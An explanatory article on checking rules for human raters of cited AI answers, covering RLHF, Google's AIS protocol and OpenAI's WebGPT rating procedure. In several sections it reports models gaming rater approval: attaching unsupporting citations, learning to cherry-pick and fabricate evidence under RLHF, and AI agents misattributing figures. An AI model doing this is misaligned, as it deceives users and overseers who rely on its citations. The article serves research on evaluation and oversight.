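# Requiring raters to verify cited sources before approving model answers

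## What the checking rule is and what it should achieve

AI chatbots and search tools often support their answers with citations, such as a numbered link, a title or a quoted passage. The companies that build these tools pay people to judge the answers, and they use the judgments to compare and train models. Papers call these people annotators, labelers or raters. A rater who sees a citation may take it as proof without looking at the source. The checking rule prevents this by requiring raters to compare each claim in an answer with the source cited for it before they approve the answer. A claim is a statement about the world that someone can check on its own.

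A careless approval does harm mainly because raters' verdicts become training data, and a model can learn to produce whatever raters approve.

### How ratings train a model

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model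 trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The reward model turns choices into numbers. In the usual version, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, every answer to a prompt $x$ has a score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

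If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices raters made. The language model then learns to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving. Developers can also skip this last round of training, sample up to 64 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues did in *WebGPT*.

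Developers still collect ratings of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" as one of the jobs crowd workers do, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as training material.

### Why an unchecked citation is a weak point

A reward model's scores can reflect only the differences that affect raters' choices. In an invented example, raters who do not open sources prefer an answer with a citation to the same answer without one 73% of the time. They choose at random between a citation that supports its claim and one that does not, because the two look alike on the screen. The fitted reward model therefore gives one point for having a citation and nothing extra if the citation supports its claim. A language model trained on those scores gains the full point by attaching any plausible reference. The real figures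 will differ, but there is some evidence for the pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that users' votes were associated with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as with supporting ones.

Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. It usually depends on a flaw in the task, such as a test that a broken program can pass. Faking a citation doesn't require such a flaw. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls the opportunity intrinsic, because any model asked for support can write a well-formed reference.

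A rater who confirms only that a link works learns rather little, because a real page may not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,649 citations that three openly available models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. All the citations were to papers or records that exist, but only 37.4% supported the claim beside them. Another 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper (10.6% according to a second model judge).

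Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained to win the approval of hurried raters. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time calls it correct, and how a reward model, which inherits the rater's mistakes, scores it. A small model, Llama-2-7B, answered two-choice questions about passages of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes. Training raised their approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. With the reward model built for this task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick and fabricate evidence. The experiment did not involve web citations, but evaluators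 were misled even with the source in front of them, which suggests that giving raters a source does not ensure they check it adequately.

### The rule step by step

For one answer, the rater does the following:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Find the source cited for each claim, and note any claim that has none.
3. Locate the passage in that source that bears on the claim.
4. Judge whether the passage, read in context, states or directly implies the whole claim.
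5. Only then give the overall verdict.

Where raters compare two answers, they go through the first four steps for both and then choose.

Splitting a passage into separate claims matters because the cited source may support only some of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI research tool wrote that the accounting firm PwC US had announced a three-year, $1 billion investment in AI, and that this was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The tool cited a PwC press release. The release supports the $1 billion figure but does not contain the percentage, which came from other documents that the tool had read but not cited. A rater who treats the passage as one claim will find the $1 billion in the release and approve both figures.

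Raters need more than two verdicts to judge whether a source supports a claim. *CompareDR* (2026) gives its model judge five: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. These also suit human raters, as does the proviso that a page that fails to load does not contradict the claim. Under the checking rule, a partial verdict is still a failure because the source must support the whole claim. How many failures should disqualify an otherwise good answer is a separate decision. On the strict reading, one is enough to withhold approval.

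Raters check whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) presents Google's test of whether a claim holds "according to" its source, and leaves truth and the quality of the source to other measures. This narrower scope makes the task feasible. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging how well a set of sources supports a claim is much easier than judging an arbitrary claim on its merits, and that raters will agree more often. The drawback is that a model can pass by choosing convenient sources, a weakness Nakano and colleagues acknowledge in their own procedure.

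### Three ways to put the source before the rater

The most demanding version of the rule requires the rater to open the cited page. The rater has to find the passage, perhaps in a long report or behind a paywall, but can then read it in context, including any qualification that follows it.

A rating interface can find the relevant passage for raters and show it next to the answer. In WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web, the model saved extracts while it browsed, and raters read those. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) recommend both such tools and written criteria for citations, because even expert raters can judge citations lazily.

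Alternatively, the answer itself can quote the source, as in DeepMind's GopherCite system. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes one evaluation in which raters were instructed not to visit the cited webpages. This approach saves raters the most time but gives them the least context. If the model picks the extract, whether for the interface or for the answer, it also chooses the evidence that raters use to check its claim.

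The choice of version also affects what the reward model can learn. WebGPT's reward model received the references with the answer, so it could in principle compare them. If the rater opens a page but the reward model gets only a link, the model is trained on the rater's verdict without the text that justified it. Hou and colleagues gave four model judges, one of them trained as a reward model, pairs of cited answers without the sources, and damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was not statistically significant for two of the judges. The judges reacted mostly to how a reference looked, which suggests that a reward model without the sources may miss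 part of what careful human checking finds.

### Three quantities to measure

Whether the rule works depends on whether raters follow it, whether following it changes their verdicts, and how long it takes. The compliance rate covers the first:

$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\text{answers on which the rater did the required checking}}{\text{answers rated}}$$

The overturn rate covers changed verdicts:

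$$\text{overturn rate} = \frac{\text{answers approved on reading and rejected after checking}}{\text{answers approved on reading}}$$

The time cost is the extra work:

$$\text{time cost} = \frac{\text{rater minutes with checking} - \text{rater minutes without}}{\text{answers rated}}$$

Researchers can also divide the time by the number of claims, which makes long and short answers easier to compare. To find out how much time checking adds, they need to compare a figure such as ten minutes per answer with the time the same work takes without checking.

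The overturn rate is the hardest of these to measure because the same rater has to judge the same answer twice, once before checking the sources and once after. Comparing the approval rates of one group that checks sources and another that doesn't is still useful, but the difference mixes the effect of the sources with ordinary differences between raters, which are substantial. Raters in the WebGPT project, all trained on the same detailed procedure, agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a second rater would have rejected some of the first rater's approvals anyway.

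Even a single rater sometimes changes their mind on a second reading without checking the source, so a careful study would have some raters judge the answer twice without seeing the cited page. The overturn rate also omits cases where a rater first rejects an answer and then finds that the source supports it.

### An invented example

Suppose raters read 100 answers and approve 80, of which 20 contain a claim that the cited source does not support. The rule requires raters to check all 80, but they check only half of the sound answers and half of the faulty ones. They notice the fault in 80% of the faulty answers they check, and they never reject a sound answer by mistake.

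Raters then check 10 of the 20 faulty answers, catching 8 and missing 2. With the 10 they don't check, 12 faulty answers stay approved. The observed overturn rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If raters had checked every answer and made no mistakes, it would have been 25%.

| Checking | Compliance rate | Faults noticed when checked | Caught | Still approved | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 20 | 0% |
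| As in the example | 50% | 80% | 8 | 12 | 10% |
| Every answer, same care | 100% | 80% | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Every answer, perfectly | 100% | 100% | 20 | 0 | 25% |

The observed rate is the product of three numbers: the share of approved answers that are faulty, the compliance rate and the share of faults that raters notice. Here that is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. The same 10% would come out if only 8 of the 80 answers were faulty and raters checked everything perfectly. A low overturn rate can therefore mean good answers or poor checking, and without the compliance rate nobody can tell which. (The product holds only if checks fall evenly. Raters who skip the long, difficult sources will probably skip more than their share of the faults.)

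If each check in the same example takes six minutes, the 40 checks on approved answers take four hours, or half an hour per fault caught. Checking all 80 with the same care takes eight hours and catches 16 faults, again half an hour each. Higher compliance therefore takes more time in total but the same time per fault.

A check that catches 8 faults in 20 fails as quality control, because 12 of the 72 answers still approved, or one in six, are faulty. But it can be enough for training to discourage empty citations. The raters described earlier prefer a cited answer to an uncited one 73% of the time. If they now catch an empty citation in 40% of cases, and reject the answer whenever they do, an answer with an empty citation wins only 0.6 × 73%, or about 44%, of its comparisons with an uncited one. With these numbers, its win rate falls to 50% at a catch rate of about 32%. This assumes that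 the reward model can tell an empty citation from a sound one. If it can't, the penalty falls on all cited answers, including those with sound citations.

### What agreement figures mean

Studies of rating nearly always report agreement, the share of cases in which two raters gave the same verdict. The percentage means little without the share that chance alone would produce. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons that users had voted on, and experts and users agreed 68% of the time once ties were out. Coin-flipping would give 50%. Measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this, and for two raters the idea is

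$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The 68% becomes 0.36. When Hou and colleagues checked how steady their model judges were under a reworded prompt, they reported at least 84% raw agreement alongside a kappa of at least 0.67, which shows how far apart the two scales can sit.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the others, as is often the case with citations. If two raters each mark a random 90% of claims as supported without reading anything, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), but their corrected agreement will be zero.

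Even a high corrected agreement figure is not evidence that anyone opened a source. Two raters who both skip the sources and judge an answer by how confident it sounds can agree closely and be wrong about the same claims.

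## Google's Attributable to Identified Sources protocol

In the fourth step of the checking rule, raters judge whether a passage supports a whole claim, so they need a definition of support that they can all apply in the same way. Rashkin and colleagues at Google posted one in December 2021, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). They turned it into instructions for raters, tried the instructions on the output of 18 model versions, and recorded how much the raters agreed and how long they took.

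### The "according to" test

Raters test a claim by putting "according to the source" in front of it and asking whether the resulting sentence is accurate. Most of the formal definition specifies what kind of sentence can follow those words.

The basic unit is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can understand once they know the time at which to read it. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and neither does "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it gives no point in time. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies because the reader can count back from the time of reading.

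Take a standalone proposition $s$, read at time $t$, and a source $P$ that the system supplied with it. Then

$$(s,t) \text{ is attributable to } P \iff \text{a generic hearer would affirm: "According to } P,\ s\text{"}$$

with whatever level of confidence the evaluators choose to demand. In the Harrison example, $P$ is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't mention his age. A reader gets 25 by subtraction, and Rashkin and colleagues count the claim as attributable, so the test allows simple inference.

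It is less clear how much inference the protocol allows. In another example, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The "generic hearer" is an idealization, because the verdict comes from a pool of raters who know different things and differ in how strictly they apply the test.

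Sentences in real answers often depend on what came before them. Suppose a user asks for Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The rater has to judge the explicature of this reply. Linguists use that term for a paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning in context but makes sense on its own. Rashkin and colleagues write $E(c,s)$ for the explicature of sentence $s$ in context $c$.

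| Reply in the Harrison conversation | Explicature | Can the test apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "25 years old" | George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released | Yes |
| "the band was The Beatles" | None, because it is unclear which band the reply means | No |
| "Have you heard that album?" | Have you heard the album "Wonderwall Music"? | No, because a question asserts nothing |

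The full definition has four conditions. A sentence $s$ in context $c$ is AIS if:

1. the system supplies a source $P$ along with it;
2. its meaning in context is clear, so that $E(c,s)$ exists;
3. $E(c,s)$ is a standalone proposition;
4. a generic hearer would affirm "According to $P$, $E(c,s)$".

Raters don't need to learn this vocabulary. Their instructions are to work out what information the answer provides, using sample paraphrases as a guide, and then decide whether it accurately represents the source. They apply a journalist's standard, which is whether the person who wrote the source would accept the answer as a fair account of it.

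### Two stages, with the source hidden at first

The rater first sees the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether all of the answer is understandable. If the rater says no, the task ends. If the rater says yes, the source appears, and the rater says whether it supports everything in the answer. Both are yes-or-no questions.

Raters don't see the source at first because people fill gaps in a text when they can. The instructions include a news summary that puts "the magnitude" at 7.9 without naming an earthquake. A rater with the article open would know that it means the one in Kathmandu and might not notice that the summary never identifies it. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict judgments of clarity.

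In the second stage, a single unsupported detail fails the whole answer. One sample answer states that the New York subway opened in late 1904, but the source gives only the year, so the correct verdict is "not fully attributable". Giving one verdict per answer keeps the task simple and lets raters reject summaries whose sentences each match the article but mislead when put together, for instance because they put events in the wrong order. However, a nearly perfect answer gets the same mark as a wholly invented one, and long answers fail more easily. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims would pass about 60% of the time.

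Raters can also flag and skip an item for reasons such as garbled text, a source too short to judge from, or a source only an expert could follow. Skipping expert-level sources limits what the results can show about checking technical or medical answers, where raters may need the most help.

Rashkin and colleagues later tested three other designs on 200 news summaries, using untrained raters. One dropped the first question, another replaced yes-or-no answers with a five-point scale, and the third had raters judge each sentence. All three ranked the models in the same order as the original design. The five-point scale agreed slightly more with expert verdicts, but only when scores below five counted as failures, and the difference was not statistically significant.

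### The raters and their verdicts

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, did the rating in the main study. They were native speakers of Indian English without a background in linguistics, and they worked for a supplier under a project manager. Their training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items per task type, in which they justified every verdict in writing. The researchers checked the justifications for common errors and revised the instructions. They then inspected some later ratings and settled hard cases the annotators had collected.

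Five annotators judged each item, and the majority verdict counted. The items came from four datasets, usually 200 for each model. QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia contain conversations, CNN/DailyMail contains news articles with summaries, and ToTTo contains tables with one-sentence descriptions. The annotators also rated the reference answers, which people wrote and developers use as examples of a good response. Each score below is a share of only the outputs that annotators found understandable.

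| Dataset | Model outputs judged attributable, lowest to highest model | Reference answers judged attributable |
|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 22–88% | 88% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 20–92% | 16% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 87–99% | 54% |
| ToTTo | 85–89% | 91% |

Scores on QReCC vary widely because models were deliberately tested with and without the source document, as a check. Two sizes of fine-tuned T5, an early Google language model, scored 87% and 88% with the document but only 22% and 25% without it. On news summaries, a system that copied sentences from the article scored 99%, and one that wrote its own scored 87%. Both results are what one would expect if the annotators were comparing answers with sources.

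The human-written texts scored low because they included details that weren't in the source shown to raters. Writers of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were supposed to be engaging as well as informative, so one reply about Kentucky opens by saying that the writer's parents come from there. The CNN/DailyMail summaries come from highlights that journalists wrote for readers who could also see the headline and pictures. One states that Blackpool are bottom of the league, which the article doesn't mention. A QReCC reference answer dates the musical "Carousel" to 1945, but the attached passage gives no year. Some of these unsupported statements are true, but a model that learns from such references still learns to add details its source doesn't contain.

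None of these figures is an overturn rate, because in the first stage annotators said only that they understood the text, and nobody asked whether they would have approved it. About 12% of the answers from the T5 models that had the document failed after annotators saw the source, as did 46% of the reference summaries. Compliance is also uncertain, because the interface displayed the source but there was no direct measure of how much of it anyone read.

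### Agreement, experts and audits

Two annotators agreed on whether the source supported the text between 88% and 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha for these judgments ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia. Agreement on whether the text was understandable varied more, from an alpha of 0.46 for news summaries to 0.91 for QReCC.

Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 items from each of two datasets, first separately and then through discussion. Individual annotators matched these expert ratings 86% of the time for summaries (alpha 0.61) and 78% of the time for QReCC (alpha 0.54) when judging whether the source supported the text. They matched the experts only 60% of the time when judging whether a summary was understandable (alpha −0.04, no better than chance).

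Most disagreements between annotators and experts involved vague wording, and the experts were usually stricter. One answer described a charity fund that John Mayer had set up, but the source passage called the founder only "mayer". Annotators accepted this and the experts did not. The annotators' reading was defensible, since the same passage mentions auctions of "john mayer items". But if the experts' standard is right, the annotators were all too lenient, and measuring their agreement with one another would not reveal it.

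The verdicts looked better in the internal audits. A project lead on the annotators' own team re-examined samples of individual verdicts and judged 99% sound for conversations, 98% for summaries and 96% for tables. The lead checked 4%, 7% and 26% of the verdicts respectively, so reported quality was lowest where the lead checked the largest share. Rashkin and colleagues note this and consider the figure for tables the most representative.

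A larger random sample shouldn't by itself lower the average, but a small sample can easily contain no errors. The first conversational audit covered about 26 verdicts and found none. If the true rate of sound verdicts had been 96%, about one in three samples of that size would have been free of errors. The gap between 98% in the audit of summaries and 86% agreement with the experts probably has another cause too, which may be that the lead read the instructions as leniently as the team did.

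### What the falling completion times show

Annotators became much faster as the study went on. The table shows the average number of seconds an annotator took to complete one item, including both stages.

| Task | Pilot, with written justifications | Start of main rating | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational answers | 375 | 137 | 73 |
| Descriptions of tables | 325 | 238 | 194 |
| News summaries | 687 | 308 | 264 |

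The first drop, from the pilot to the start of the main rating, came when annotators no longer had to write justifications. Writing them takes time, so ending the requirement must explain part of the drop. But by then the annotators had also practised and had clearer instructions, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

Justifications can't explain the second drop in rating time, because raters didn't have to write them at either point. Rating became 46% faster for conversational answers, 19% for tables and 14% for summaries, which Rashkin and colleagues attribute to experience. Audited quality went from 100% in the first three rounds to 97% in the last for conversational answers, from 100% to 94% for tables, and from 67% to 100% for summaries, though the 67% rests on about half a dozen verdicts. These results fit practice better than carelessness as the main cause,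 since carelessness should have lowered quality more, but audits this small could miss a modest decline.

The mix of items may also have changed. The times for conversational answers combine QReCC, where the source is a passage, with Wizard of Wikipedia, where it is a single sentence. If more of the later items came from Wizard of Wikipedia, the average would have fallen even if raters worked the same way. In the later design trial, untrained raters took an average of 204 seconds to judge a news summary under the original two-stage design, a minute less than the trained team at its fastest. Speed on this task evidently depends on who the raters are and the conditions they work under, so faster rating isn't necessarily a sign of practice.

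These times cover the whole task, not just checking, but one result suggests that checking takes up most of the total. When the researchers removed the first question and left only the comparison with the source, the average was 210 seconds, no shorter than with both questions. Asking for a verdict on each sentence raised the average to 258 seconds.

Raters in every version of the trial said that reading the source took longest. They could stop early if they found a passage that matched the summary, but they had to read the whole document to conclude that support was missing. Unsupported answers, which the verification rule is meant to catch, therefore take the longest to judge properly. Each item also needed five verdicts, so at the raters' final speeds, one conversational answer took about six minutes of rater time in total and one news summary about 22.

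### AIS measures attribution and was not built as a condition for approval

Rashkin and colleagues designed AIS to score and compare models. Their annotators did not decide whether an answer was good enough to approve, and the instructions told them to ignore its relevance to the question. In one example, a user asks when the British Invasion in music happened, and the model lists some of the bands. The source names the same bands, so the response is AIS even though it doesn't answer the question.

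The paper mentions that AIS could serve "as a pre-condition" for other measures of quality, which is close to how the checking rule uses it. Turning the protocol into such a rule would require adding an overall verdict that depends on the result of the second stage. It would also give raters work that the study's annotators didn't have to do. Each item in the study came with one source attached, so annotators never had to follow a link, match several citations to several claims, or decide how to treat a claim with no citation.

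### From human verdicts to automatic ones

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) built a task around the protocol in *Attributed Question Answering*. A system must give a short answer to a question and point to a Wikipedia paragraph that supports it. Raters practised with feedback until they performed well, then answered the two AIS questions. The majority vote of five raters decided the result.

On a set of 1,000 questions, raters judged 65.5% of the best basic system's answers attributable. That system found paragraphs first and then wrote an answer from them. Another system had PaLM, a much larger model, answer from memory and then looked for a paragraph to support the answer. Raters judged 55.6% of its answers attributable, even though its answers matched the reference answers more often (49.5% against 41.1%). A developer who compared the systems only on matches with the reference answers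 would have preferred the one with weaker support.

Because human rating was expensive, Bohnet and colleagues also tested AutoAIS, which uses a language model to check whether the paragraph implies the answer. Across systems, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the human scores. The match was much weaker on individual questions, and they warned against relying heavily on single scores. A developer can rank systems with a tool whose errors average out, but the checking rule requires a correct verdict on each answer.

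Other researchers adopted the human protocol, sometimes in a scaled-down form. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) kept both questions but used three raters and required two votes. Auditors of AI search engines borrowed the "according to" test, while DeepMind's GopherCite project used its own definition of support. The automatic version also spread. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists it among the influences on the citation precision and recall scores of ALCE, a widely used benchmark for cited answers.

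### Use in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 many evaluations kept the AIS definition but used models to do most of the rating. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 300 metrics, including AIS-based scores. They found that human evaluation varied widely between studies despite the shared definition, often with criteria that no other study used.

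Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark comes closest to an approval rule. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, cite the AIS paper for what it means to be fully faithful to a document. A response counts as accurate only if it addresses the user's request and contains no ungrounded claim. This rule combines the all-or-nothing test with the relevance check that AIS leaves out. Model judges make both decisions.

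*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared candidate judge models with human ratings of 320 responses and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 for the second version of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 72% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that, of the 68 responses people had found ungrounded, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 and GPT-5 passed 22. Newer models may do better, but a judge with these error rates would be a poor replacement for a rater who opens the source.

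AutoAIS has also had mixed results. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) used AutoAIS, Bohnet and colleagues' automatic test, to estimate how often a document supports an answer. *CiteEval* (2025) compared AutoAIS scores with people's ratings of citations and, in one of its tests, found correlations of at most 0.27. That doesn't contradict the earlier correlation of 0.96, which was calculated from average scores for whole systems and used the AIS questions themselves.

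Human raters still apply the test, mainly to small samples and smaller pieces of text. For *LAQuer* (2025), the researchers rated 160 examples themselves, fact by fact, after rewriting each fact to stand alone, much as the original definition prescribes. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) argues that a verdict on a whole document is of little use to a reader, and instead relies on human labels for each sentence of the source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, which scores citation recall, had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI research reports, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71. The paper used these labels to validate a model judge, which matched them 76% of the time and then did the rest of the rating.

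In the most recent application, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites the AIS definition and examines whether figures in papers by AI research agents come from the experiments they are supposed to describe. People labelled 256 numerical claims. Two of them labelled 48 of the claims independently, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.89. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. An automatic check that looked only for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures. A rater who searches a cited page for a figure and stops at the first match could make the same mistake, which is why the "according to" test applies to the whole proposition, including what the number measures.

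## OpenAI's WebGPT: checking required in one task out of ten

Google's researchers posted AIS in December 2021 and used its verdicts to score models, not to train them. That same month, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI published WebGPT, a system that used raters' judgments of cited answers to train a reward model. Their procedure for raters included nearly every step of the checking rule, but for most of the project they required the checking steps in only 10% of tasks.

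### What the raters saw

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-only web browser. Almost all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model issues commands to search with Bing, follow a link, scroll or find a phrase. Another command, "Quote", saves an extract from the current page with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved extracts and writes an answer with numbered citations. It can't answer unless it has saved at least one extract.

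The paper prints one answer in full, to a question about why some words are considered bad. The answer is about 130 words long, and its five extracts total about 370. It cites the second extract, from Vermont Public Radio, for the claim that each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families. The extract contains both points in almost the same words, so a rater can confirm the claim in seconds. The answer's opening claim, that everyone learns not to use certain words in public, has no citation.

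### The seven steps

In each task, a rater compared two answers to the same question:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy each reference is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
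6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they say at each level of support, and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

Raters used their own judgment for the last step, but the instructions gave a rough order of priority. Unsupported information came first, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core question. Citation errors came fourth, together with coherence.

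Nakano and colleagues counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. This is looser than the checking rule and would probably let through the uncited opening sentence about bad words. They thought independent research would be difficult and subjective, so they did not require raters to do it, though they did not forbid it.

To compare WebGPT's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers, OpenAI removed the citations, hired new contractors, and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. In the comparison with answers that people had written using the same browser, raters had the references and followed the full procedure. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time.

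### About 3,600 hours of rating

The project employed 56 contractors, 10 through the freelance site Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. They watched a video, read a detailed instruction document and did a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. Five people produced about half of the data. OpenAI paid by the hour, which removed the incentive to rush that workers can have under piecework or a commercial time limit.

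The contractors made 21,548 comparisons, at an average of about 10 minutes each:

$$\frac{21{,}548 \times 10 \text{ minutes}}{60} \approx 3{,}600 \text{ hours}$$

That is about two years of full-time work for one person. The researchers used around 16,000 of the comparisons to train the final reward models and kept the rest for evaluation. Contractors also wrote 6,209 example answers with the browser, at about 15 minutes each, which adds about 1,550 hours.

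The 10 minutes cover everything the rater did to compare two answers, including reading the question and choosing a winner. The paper gives no average for the same task without checking, so we can't tell from it how much time checking added.

To measure agreement, the researchers completed about 100 tasks themselves and had every contractor do the same ones. Researchers and contractors agreed 74% of the time, and contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If one person called a tie and the other chose a winner, that counted as half an agreement. Chance alone would give about 50%, so agreement corrected for chance is a little under 0.5. With labels this noisy, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%.

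### Did the raters check?

For most of the project, raters had to complete every part of the procedure in 10% of tasks and only the final verdict in the other 90%. Towards the end, the researchers dropped the question flags, which they felt raters were overusing, and made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every task.

If the 10% had applied throughout, raters would have had to mark the claims in about 2,150 comparisons and could have skipped the marking in about 19,400. Let $v$ be the share of optional tasks in which they did it anyway. Then

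$$\text{share of tasks with full marking} = 0.1 + 0.9\,v$$

The paper doesn't report $v$, so the share could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Even if it were known, the share would measure completed forms rather than checking, because a rater can read every extract carefully and leave the optional boxes empty, or fill in the compulsory boxes after a glance.

The completion times suggest that raters at least had time to read the extracts. If the full procedure took 30 minutes, the optional tasks must still have averaged nearly 8 minutes to bring the overall average to 10. Two answers like the one about bad words, with all their extracts, come to about 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

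The agreement figures offer a weaker hint. Contractors agreed with each other no more often than with the researchers. If they had regularly skipped extracts that the researchers read, they would probably have made the same mistakes and agreed with each other more often. But ratings of overall usefulness depend on much besides whether the extracts support the answer, and contractors may have taken more care over the shared tasks if they recognized them.

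Nakano and colleagues suspected that WebGPT invents fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. Raters would have had this difficulty even if they had done all the required checks. The researchers also asked the contractors in a survey whether they had found any shortcuts, but published only the answers to the multiple-choice questions. In those, most contractors said they enjoyed the work, and a significant minority called it repetitive.

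The design could have answered the question much better. If the software picked the compulsory tasks at random, the project included an experiment in which the same raters worked with and without the checking rule. The researchers could have compared how long the two kinds of task took and how often raters chose the answer with more unsupported claims, as marked afterwards by someone else. With about 2,150 compulsory tasks and nine times as many optional ones, they could have distinguished a difference of three percentage points from chance. The paper doesn't report such a comparison. It also has no overturn rate, because raters did not record a verdict before they saw the references.

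### Why the detailed marks did not help training

The reward model learned only from the raters' final verdicts, which the researchers simplified by merging "much better" with "better" and treating ties as a 50% preference for each answer. They also tried an auxiliary loss, an extra training task in which the reward model predicts some of the raters' other marks as well as the verdict. Such a task is meant to help the model learn the reasons for the verdict, but it did not significantly improve the model's accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

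The paper doesn't explain why. Lack of data may be one reason, since only about 1,600 of the 16,000 training comparisons would have come with compulsory marks. Voluntary marks may have come mostly from the keenest raters or the easiest answers. There was also little room for improvement, because a model can't predict verdicts much better than their consistency allows.

The experiment also measured accuracy by how well the reward model predicted which answer raters preferred. If raters paid little attention to whether claims were supported when checking was optional, the reward model could have become better at recognizing unsupported claims without becoming better at predicting raters' choices. The failed experiment is therefore poor evidence that claim-by-claim marks are useless for teaching a model to cite properly.

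A newer project had a similar result. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes an open research model trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and a separate reward for citations. Halfway through training, the developers split the run in two and switched off the citation reward in one branch. That branch averaged 61.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.6 for the branch that kept the reward. However, the model had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps before the split, and may have learned most of what it could from it.

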